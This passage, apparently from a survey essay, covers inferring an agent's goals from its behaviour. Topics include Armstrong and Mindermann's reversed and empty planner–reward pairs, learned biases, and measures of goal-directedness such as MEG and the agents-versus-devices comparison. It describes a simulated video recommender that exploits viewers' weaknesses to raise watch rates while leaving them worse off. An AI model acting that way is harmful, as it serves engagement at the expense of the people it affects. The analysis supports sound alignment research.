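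The third pair produces the original policy because two reversals cancel out. For any planner p, let −p be the planner defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every reward function R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

The same trick works on the ordinary explanation of the mouse. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, we are back to the mouse that hates cheese and chooses what it likes least. This explanation is as detailed as the ordinary one and differs from it only by two minus signs, but a machine acting on it would take the cheese away.

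The formal results assume a language that Armstrong and Mindermann call *c-reasonable*, meaning that none of the four conversions (to the three empty pairs, and to the reversed pair) ever lengthens a pair by more than c bits. It follows almost immediately that each empty pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and each reversed pair is within c bits of the original. Ordinary programming languages plausibly meet this condition, because a short loop can find the action with the highest reward and a minus sign takes one character.

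The two extra signs don't give the ordinary explanation even a small lead over the reversed one, because engineers often work with costs, which a good planner minimises, instead of rewards, which it maximises. "Cheese counts −1, and the mouse chooses the lowest total" describes a sensible mouse that loves cheese if the numbers are costs, and a perverse mouse that hates cheese if they are rewards. The description is the same in both cases, so we can't use its length to choose between them.

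Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalising a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't affect the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to consult the policy once for each possible action. But if planners can read the program that computes the rewards, a greedy planner can detect that the program just checks actions against the policy, and then follow the policy directly. Limiting only the length of the reward function doesn't exclude the mouse that wants nothing, and limiting only the length of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an observer could meet that requirement by using the first empty pair in half of all situations and the second in the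 other half.

Lewis's standard of naturalness helps exclude some of these pairs. A presumption in favour of natural contents counts against the second and third pairs in the table, because a reward for doing whatever this policy prescribes is a gerrymandered goal. Wanting nothing is not a gerrymandered goal, but the planner paired with it is tailored to the behaviour, so we would need a similar presumption about planners to exclude that pair. Neither presumption would exclude the mouse that hates cheese and chooses backwards, because hating cheese is as natural as loving it.

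### Is the ordinary explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty and reversed pairs are short. That the explanation people would accept is any longer is a conjecture about human beings, which they support with informal arguments. This matters because "within c bits" can be a wide margin. A dozen characters of program text take 96 bits, and if each extra bit halves the probability of a pair, a gap of that size makes the shorter pair about 10^29 times as probable. A reviewer of an earlier draft complained that c could be large and that the paper set no upper limit on it. In the published version, a language is reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

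So if the ordinary explanation is the shortest compatible pair, a preference for simplicity might favour it heavily over the three empty ones. The conjecture is that it isn't close to the shortest, for three reasons.

The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner has to include the exact size of every such bias in every situation. The empty pairs contain no such detail, since in them the agent never errs or always errs by the same amount.

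The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's goals and mistakes therefore seems to contain information about whoever gives it, and that information cannot be found in the policy.

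The third is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one.

None of these arguments establishes the conjecture. The first shows that the ordinary explanation is long, but a human policy is also long, and it already includes paying extra for chocolate. It lacks only the judgment that paying extra is a mistake. The second is better because it concerns such judgments, but people can disagree about a question that has a simple answer. The third would have counted equally against simple laws of physics for most of history.

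Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the point in terms of information. They write H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, because someone who knows the policy can still be unsure of the pair. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the right pair has a longer description. Suppose the shortest program for the mouse's policy is "value cheese, look ahead, choose the best route, but turn left at bells". The first empty pair then amounts to "want nothing, and do what an agent would do if it valued cheese, looked ahead, chose the best route, but turned left at bells". This is longer than the ordinary explanation because it contains that whole explanation plus a wrapper.

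This is the best argument that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, is sufficient after all. If an agent's behaviour really comes from a planner working on a goal, the shortest program for the behaviour may well contain both. That seems right for our mouse as far as the empty pairs are concerned. It is less clear for people, whose behaviour may come from many interacting parts that don't divide neatly into goals and planning.

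But even for the mouse, simplicity doesn't settle what the bell does. We can put the clause about bells in the planner, as a startle, or in the reward function, as a strong desire to turn left when a bell rings. The clause is about equally long in either place. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay defending the paper, gives human examples. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. A machine could infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since those who try it behave as if they want it. These explanations are all short and ordinary, so excluding the empty pairs would still leave open the choice that matters most for a machine meant to help people.

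Physicists also split what happens into two parts, the laws and the initial conditions. We could say that the universe began empty and that the only law is that everything then happened as it did. That is also a wrapper around the shortest description of history, but nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics, so the argument may seem to prove too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that such differences are harmless in physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require makes the same predictions as Einstein's theory, so an engineer can use either. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make the same predictions, but a machine that maximised the reward function from one would act very differently from a machine that maximised the reward function from the other.

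The reply explains why the problem is more urgent for goals, but it doesn't show that simplicity works less well for goals. Lewis also cared about distinctions that don't affect what happens, such as whether a regularity is a law or an accident, and he didn't think simplicity in an arbitrary language could settle them.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree in their judgements of each other's goals, so they must share such assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong give two examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, which isn't a good thing, and moral values outrank tastes in food. They compare learning values to *semi-supervised* learning, where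 a program gets correct answers for some of its data and has to work out the rest. The normative assumptions correspond to the correct answers.

Their model of a video recommender shows why behaviour can't replace them. Each video has five features that appeal to a viewer's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit a weakness, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the viewer watches to the end is

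exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the viewer's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the viewer's weaknesses. The two distances enter the formula in the same way, so no viewing record could reveal which five features are the preferences. But the difference matters to the viewer. A simulated recommender that knew everything about its viewers and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, and left viewers worse off than if they had done something else (an average of −2.4, where doing something else counts 0). A recommender that chose the video each viewer would most prefer got only 46% of its choices watched to the end, but its viewers gained about 3.

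Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is apt for the machine, which will use the reward function to decide what to do, but less apt for the agent, because the mouse's desire for cheese is a fact about the mouse. An observer who can't determine that fact from behaviour is in much the same position as a doctor whose patient's symptoms fit two diseases. The assumption used to choose between the explanations could then be an ordinary factual one, and it could be wrong.

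Armstrong debated how many assumptions would be enough with a commenter who thought a few obvious ones would do. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it, though stabbing oneself was equally possible. If we assume that making the sandwich was the better choice by that person's own standards, we can rule out the reversed reward function and the one that values nothing. Armstrong answered that many other reward functions remain, and that listing enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing down the right one by hand. The commenter pointed out that each example excludes a large class of reward functions at once. Neither had a worked-out list, and it is hard to judge who was right without trying to write one.

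Lewis's principles of Rationalization and Charity are assumptions of this kind, and Rationalization excludes a Karl who chooses backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann's results explain why Lewis couldn't have replaced these principles with simplicity.

The difficulty resembles Elga's zero-fit problem, in which very different theories of an infinite run of coin tosses all assign the actual run probability zero. Fit doesn't separate the candidates in either case, though here the reason is that they all fit perfectly. The coin theories still predict different shares of heads, which can be observed, so a better measure of fit, such as Elga's typicality, can rank them. Compatible pairs, however, make the same predictions about everything the agent would ever do, so ranking them requires a standard other than fit to its behaviour.

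### Looking inside the agent

The agent's mechanism could provide further evidence of its goals, since two agents can have the same policy but work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern only the policy. In an appendix, they describe a poker player called Alice who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

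If Alice is a program, we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, so she wants money. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half, so she wants Bob to win. We can infer her goal this way only if the part of the program labelled as her chance of winning actually represents it, and a brain has no such labels.

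Sometimes even a complete and correctly labelled mechanism isn't enough to determine what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the switch is like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. We know everything about how this agent works, but that knowledge doesn't favour any of the three interpretations. A commenter objected that asking what the agent wants makes no more sense than asking what a retractable pen wants when someone presses its button and it stops leaving marks. That seems right for this agent, but Armstrong answered that many human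 values change in the same way, under influences that may or may not matter to what we value.

Facts about how an agent is built help most when it contains something like a goal. If part of the mouse's brain represents where the cheese is, and another part compares routes by how quickly they reach it, then the mouse is not merely following a fixed list of turns, however short that explanation is. But we still have to decide what makes an inner state a desire. If a desire is a state that tends to bring about what it is a desire for, roughly as in Lewis's account of folk psychology, then the mouse's inner state is a desire for cheese and the reversed explanation fails. This definition is an assumption about minds, but few people would reject it.

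### Learning the planner from data

A second approach is to learn the goal and the planner together, assuming as little as possible about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with simulated agents in small mazes. Some agents chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or gave in to nearby temptations. Each kind also had a noisy version.

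The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, even when its goals differ. This rules out inventing a new planner for every maze, but not the reversed explanation, because an agent could act against its goals in every maze. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer already knows its goals in some of the mazes. In the first case, they trained a neural network to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and the inferred goals together to fit the agent's behaviour. In the second, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known goals and used it to infer the goals in another 1,000.

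The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all agents. It also shows how often each method predicted the moves of a perfectly rational agent after the researchers moved the walls.

| What the method assumes about the agent | Share of possible reward | Correct predictions, rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
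| It makes noisy choices | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| It is close to rational, and the method learns the details | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Its goals in some mazes are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Nothing except that it always plans in the same way | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about the goals. Accurate predictions of an agent's next moves therefore don't show that an inferred goal is right.

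The near-rational method shows that a weak assumption can be enough in simple cases, but its neural network planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the methods that learned the planner recovered 87 to 89%. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that all the methods in the last three rows share.

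Another weak assumption is that the agent learns from experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a learner whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. This excludes the reversed explanation, because a mouse that hated cheese and kept eating it for ever would violate the assumption. An observer can then find out which action is best. In the simplest case, the observer only has to guess at each step that the learner's previous action is the only one with any reward.

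That guess resembles the second empty pair, which rewards whatever the mouse does. It leads to good choices among the same options but doesn't show how good the others are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't do much better. Whatever method the observer uses, its errors about the size of the rewards will keep adding up at a constant rate for some learner of this kind. If a mouse settles on cheese and never touches bread again, we can't tell whether bread is nearly as good or disgusting. To recover the sizes, they assume more about the planner, namely that the learner comes to choose noisily in the way the standard model describes and that the observer knows how noisy it is.

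### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for the missing constraint in the relations between a person's values. Most of us have never had the chance to show that we don't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Other people still know it, because they know that we want to stay healthy and that scorpions sting. In the same way, if Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from that and her beliefs about vaccines we can infer that she values not having flu. A reward function that simply gave her points for being vaccinated would miss the connection.

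On this account, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. Suppose having flu counts −100 for Miriam and not having it counts 0, and she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Without vaccination the expected value is −10, and with it −4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it.

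This structure is useful for extending a partial list of values to new situations, which is the problem de Font-Reaulx mainly wants to solve. It also counts against a goal like wanting to make exactly the turns one makes, because that goal treats every turn as valuable for its own sake, while a desire for cheese explains all the turns at once. But it doesn't determine which values are positive and which are negative. If we reverse every basic value, every derived value reverses too, and the formula still holds. A Miriam who wants flu would then value being vaccinated at −6, and to explain why she got vaccinated, we would have to say that she chooses what she values least. Setting every value to zero also satisfies the formula.

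De Font-Reaulx excludes the reversed Miriam by assuming that people act to achieve what they want, and supports the account with neuroscientific evidence that the brain calculates expected values. This evidence is about how people are built, so it would support the account less strongly for an agent whose inner workings we can't examine or don't understand.

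## Measures of how goal-directed a system is, 2018 to 2025

The methods described so far assume that a system has a goal and try to identify it. The dot in Baker's animations had no goal, but the programs that modelled people's judgements of it always assigned it one, because they had no option for a dot without a goal. Since 2018, several researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is.

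Most measures of goal-directedness start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has the beliefs and desires that the most predictive interpretation gives it. He foresaw the problem of goals tailored to fit behaviour. The lectern he was speaking from, for example, seems to qualify as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose a desire to match, so the stance doesn't improve our predictions. A measure of goal-directedness has to calculate how much the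 stance does improve them.

### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A *device* description states directly which output follows which input, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description states a goal and derives the outputs that would best serve it. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "heat the room when it is too cold" and the agent description "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo, the agent description "it wants to win at Go" is shorter, even though the network only reacts to the board, because a device description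 would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule. Let M_d be the average probability that the candidate devices give to the recorded outputs, with each device weighted by its prior probability, and let M_g be the same average for the candidate goals. If agents and devices are equally probable beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

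Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior of 2^−ℓ for a description ℓ bits long. With this prior, −log₂ M_g is roughly the best goal's misfit plus its description length, the same total we calculated for the mouse at twenty junctions. Simplicity and fit therefore both affect the measure. Strength affects it only through the recorded steps, because a description that allows many alternatives to those steps gives them a low probability.

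Length alone is a poor prior for telling agents from devices. A short program can work out the best actions for any goal, and combining that program with a goal produces a device. The best agent description can therefore never beat the best device description by more than the length of the program. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But agents are then not penalised for the time they spend planning, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest restoring the balance by, for example, counting the length of a goal twice, although the theory doesn't require a factor of two.

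They tested a simpler version in a small maze with four coloured balloons, where the experimenter moves a triangle along a chosen path. The candidate devices react to the triangle's last move and to what is in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. The candidate agents each want one of the four balloons and make mistakes at a fixed rate. The calculation averages over all error rates, as we did to get 12.0 bits for the mouse. The table gives the results converted to bits, where lower is better.

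| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 93.0 | 132.9 with one fixed goal, 43.7 if the goal may change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

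Running in circles favours the device description by odds of nearly 300 million to one. Turning at every wall the triangle meets also favours it. The long route to the blue balloon still favours the agent description, because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. A high probability of "device" or "agent" means only that the other description is worse. For the random path, the probability of "device" is 92%, but assuming that every direction is equally likely takes 200 bits, fewer than either description.

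The path with a change of direction looks like an agent's only if the agent may switch goals; otherwise it looks like a device's. Orseau and colleagues set the chance of a switch at step t to 1/(t + 1). Under this rule, the chance that our mouse changes goal right after junction 20 would be about 5%. This handles the switch hypothesis by treating a change at any particular moment as improbable, independently of the record.

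This experiment allowed only four goals, so a goal tailored to the path could not win. People might well say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. Suppose we add "wants to run in circles" as one of a thousand equally probable goals, and that it makes exactly one move best at each step. Naming it takes 10.0 bits, and encoding 25 correct moves with an unknown error rate takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. The agent description then totals 14.7 bits, which is shorter than the device description's 26.0.

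Making the list of candidate goals longer can also have the opposite effect, changing the mouse from an agent to a device. Suppose our mouse met cheese ten times on each side and made one error on each. Describing the mouse as a device that learns separate reactions to smells on the left and on the right takes 13.6 bits. Describing it as an agent takes 12.0 bits if cheese is the only candidate goal, but about 18.6 if cheese is one of a hundred.

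### The best noisy optimiser

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance instead of with devices. For a utility function U, they take every level of average utility that an agent could achieve, and find the most random policy that achieves it. Each of these policies is a prediction of how an agent with that goal and that much skill would behave. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy π is the advantage of the best such prediction over chance:

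MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π[Σ (log q(D | what the agent observes) − log 1/n)]

Here q ranges over the predictions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy because it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success, which they describe as following Occam's razor. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might make all its mistakes on the left, but wanting cheese doesn't imply that, so the prediction shouldn't assume it. When the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings, the most random policies are those of the noisy-choice model, one for each value of β.

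A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per turn, and one that always does scores 1 bit. Our mouse, with 18 correct turns out of 20, scores 10.6 bits in total, which is the difference between the coin-toss hypothesis's misfit of 20 bits and the error-rate hypothesis's 9.4. MEG therefore measures fit, and it doesn't penalise the length of the goal or the need to state the error rate. Strength affects the score in one way, because a goal that most policies serve equally well can't predict behaviour much better than chance.

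Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. This removes an arbitrary choice of units, but it also gives a mouse that always avoids cheese a full bit per turn for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This would distinguish seeking from avoiding, but it assumes that agents are not systematically bad at getting what they want.

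If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen set. The set might contain every function of some *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. That example has effectively three candidates: preferring cheese, preferring its absence, and indifference.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any such measure must exclude utility functions tailored to the behaviour. If the target variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. They therefore leave the actions out of the target variables, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

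Leaving out the actions isn't enough if they can be inferred from the remaining variables. Suppose the target variables record separately whether the mouse got the cheese at each of the twenty junctions. A utility function that assigns higher utility to missing the cheese at junctions 7 and 13 and getting it everywhere else then scores the full 20 bits, against 10.6 for one that values cheese at every junction. If there is only one variable for getting cheese, with the same value at every junction, no utility function can express the exceptions. The choice of variables restricts which goals can be attributed, as natural properties do in Lewis's account, but the modeller makes this choice.

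The experiments used a grid of four rows by ten columns with a cliff along the top edge. An agent had to get from the top left corner to the top right while the wind sometimes pushed it towards the cliff. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version, first on the reward it maximised and then on the best utility function a small neural network could find.

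| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Best score the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that values only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. In the first row the network did worse than the actual reward, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

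Another experiment made the agent choose at random some of the time. Both scores fell towards zero as the share of random choices rose, as they should. But with a share of 10%, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the utility function found by the network scored 26.1. This is probably because the agent chose at random as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the noisy-choice model assumes that serious mistakes are rare. The highest-scoring goal was far from the one the policy served, so MEG can show that behaviour is goal-directed without identifying the goal.

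The score also covers only the situations that the agent actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first step takes them into different parts of the environment. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a related problem for Dennett's idea in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). Arguments that AI systems are dangerous usually concern what the systems will do in circumstances unlike any so far, and a goal that predicted past behaviour well may not predict behaviour there. jbkjr replied that we can require a goal to predict well in new situations, but agreed that expecting it to do so takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

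### Every deterministic policy is uniquely best for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask when a system behaves as a rational agent should, and leave open whether it is "truly" an agent. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer interprets the system by describing a *teleo-environment*, which combines an environment that the system supposedly takes itself to be in with a success signal that may occur at any step. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

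This gives the interpreter more freedom than inverse reinforcement learning does, because the imagined environment need not resemble the real one. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, any policy is permissible. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that the policy must be the *only* best one. They prove that a policy meets this condition for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that chooses at random can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible.

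That imagined environment is an extreme example of a tailored goal. Fit is all-or-nothing here, as in Lewis's 1983 model of Karl, and the tailored goal fits. It is also the strongest possible hypothesis, since it implies everything the system would ever do. Simplicity isn't a criterion, so nothing counts against the tailored goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better, and they doubt that this one would ever be useful.

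An interpretation of a system can remain consistent over time if, after each observation, we update the beliefs we attribute to the system by Bayes' rule and also assume that it has not succeeded yet. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's first step succeeded, and the second step matters only if the first one failed. The system should then choose the second step that is best if the first one failed, even though it probably succeeded. But this consistency holds for every permissible interpretation of a system without limits on its reasoning, including one tailored to fit its behaviour.

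They suspect that the missing constraint is a limit on memory or reasoning. Such limits can change which policies an interpretation singles out. For example, a driver who can't remember whether they have already passed an exit may do best to turn off at random, so a random policy can be the single best policy among those without memory. But to use this idea, an observer has to decide which limits the system has, which is again an assumption about the planner.

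*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, calls into question whether agents and devices can in principle be told apart as Orseau and colleagues propose. The theorem doesn't refute their proposal, because they never assumed that only agents behave optimally for some goal. They compare how briefly each kind of description accounts for the behaviour, and the goal of doing exactly what the system does takes at least as long to describe as the behaviour itself. The theorem does show that the distinction depends entirely on the priors and the choice of candidate descriptions.

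### A maze without cheese, and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard object that definitions like MEG give absurd results. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and wandering at random is as good as any other policy. They conclude that such definitions make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

MacDermott and colleagues had proved the opposite, that an agent's score for a goal it can't affect is always zero. If nothing the mouse does affects a utility function, all policies earn the same average utility. The most random of them is to choose by chance, and since this is the only policy the goal predicts, it can't predict the mouse's behaviour better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed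 towards the cheese. That is true, but the score they share is still zero. The objection would apply to a measure that divided each score by the highest possible one.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way, so it is less clear that the proposition applies. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this depends on what counts as affecting a utility function. But the proof requires only that all policies earn the same utility, which is true here too, so the score is again zero.

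A score of zero means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, but MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. In the maze without cheese, a starving mouse scores the same as one that hates cheese, and we would have to move them to another maze to tell them apart. A low score can also come from inability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal.

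Their objection that any goal can be refined further is harder to answer. Wanting cheese, for example, can be refined into wanting this piece of cheese. If the observer doesn't know the goal, adding finer goals to the set can raise the highest score but never lower it, so MEG gives no reason to stop at "wants cheese". Penalising goals with longer descriptions would give a reason, but the result would again depend on the language used to describe them.

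MEG can't reliably separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. If the mouse's turns affect its hunger only through whether it gets cheese, for example, it scores at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting to be full. MacDermott and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an observer needn't look far into the future for evidence of a goal. But it also means we can't tell from the highest score whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

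Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze, each of which chooses its route by guessing what the other will do. A single-agent model leaves out this mutual guessing, and models that include it quickly become too large to compute. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to compute.

They argue that looking inside the system does not easily solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, since they tested only raw weights. The same information might be easy to find in the networks' activations as they process an input.

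### The observer's choice of model

All these measures score a system relative to a model that somebody has to choose, and the score can depend heavily on that choice. Dennett's lectern, for example, scores zero on MEG if staying put is its only option in the model, because there is nothing to predict. If the model lists both "stay" and "leave" as options, the lectern always stays, so it gets the highest possible score for the goal of staying where it is. We would reject the second model because we know a lectern can't leave, but it may be much less obvious what an unfamiliar system could have done.

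Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that before calling something an agent, an observer must decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to consider as causes, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting to circumstances. They call these decisions a *reference frame*. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so in some frame. Occam's razor and maximum entropy can exclude such goals, but on this view they are also part of the frame.

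Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose one. There may still be good reasons to choose one frame over another, and they suggest that usefulness for prediction might be such a reason. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the frame, it belongs to a perspective rather than to the system, and proposes looking instead at how a system processes information. This avoids some of the observer's choices but still requires deciding which kind of processing matters.

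Dennett's rule for choosing candidate goals is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and to attribute a bizarre desire only if a special story explains it. The rule resembles Lewis's principle of charity. It works well for animals, whose needs we can study separately from the behaviour we want to explain, but gives less guidance about a triangle in a maze.

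Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score describes only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They are half right, since the score does depend on the framework, but two observers who agree on the options, the variables and the candidate goals will compute the same score, whatever they want it to be. Dennett similarly says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective fact. In this sense a score is as objective as a speed measured relative to the ground. But physicists can convert a speed relative to the ground into one relative to a train, while no rule converts a score based on four candidate goals into one based on a thousand.

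How much the choice of goal list matters varies from case to case. Over a few hundred junctions, a mouse that nearly always turns towards the cheese will score well on any reasonable list that includes cheese, and a mouse that turns at random will score close to zero on any short list. It would be misleading to call the difference between these two mice a matter of perspective. But adding a single goal to the list changed whether the triangle that runs in circles counted as an agent. In a case like that, Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion holds unless the observer can defend the list on grounds other than the behaviour itself.

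## Philosophers' arguments that any beliefs and desires can be made to fit, 2016 to 2026

Every measure of goal-directedness depends on a list of candidate goals. Some results in decision theory seem to avoid this by deriving an agent's desires and beliefs from its preferences alone. If these results worked for Lewis's all-knowing interpreter, they would rule out perverse interpretations of Karl, such as the one on which he wants someone to burn his charitable donations. Since 2016, philosophers have argued that the results don't work for this interpreter, and have found further ways to make strange attitudes fit an agent's behaviour.

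### What a representation theorem determines

A *representation theorem* states that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning that there are probabilities and utilities on which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A typical axiom is that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. An early version by Frank Ramsey was published in 1931, after his death, and Leonard Savage published another in 1954. In both, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

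Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, says explicitly that this uniqueness is relative to a particular theory of how beliefs and desires produce preferences. Suppose Karla can bet on either rain or dry weather tomorrow. Both bets pay the same prize if they win, and losing is worth 0. She bets on rain.

| Interpretation | Probability of rain | Value of winning in the rain | Value of winning in the dry | Bet on rain | Bet on dry |
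|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| She enjoys winning more in the rain | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second interpretation lowers the probability of rain and raises the value of winning in the rain by a matching factor. If we rescale the values of all other prizes in the same way, every bet on the weather keeps its expected utility, so all Karla's choices stay the same.

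Savage's theorem excludes the second interpretation because his formula gives each prize a single value, whatever the weather. That is an assumption about Karla, and her bets can't confirm it. The theorem also assumes that she maximises expected utility. We could instead reverse the sign of every utility and suppose that she prefers whatever has the lowest expected utility, as Armstrong and Mindermann did with planners and rewards.

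### Three ways for a theorem to fail

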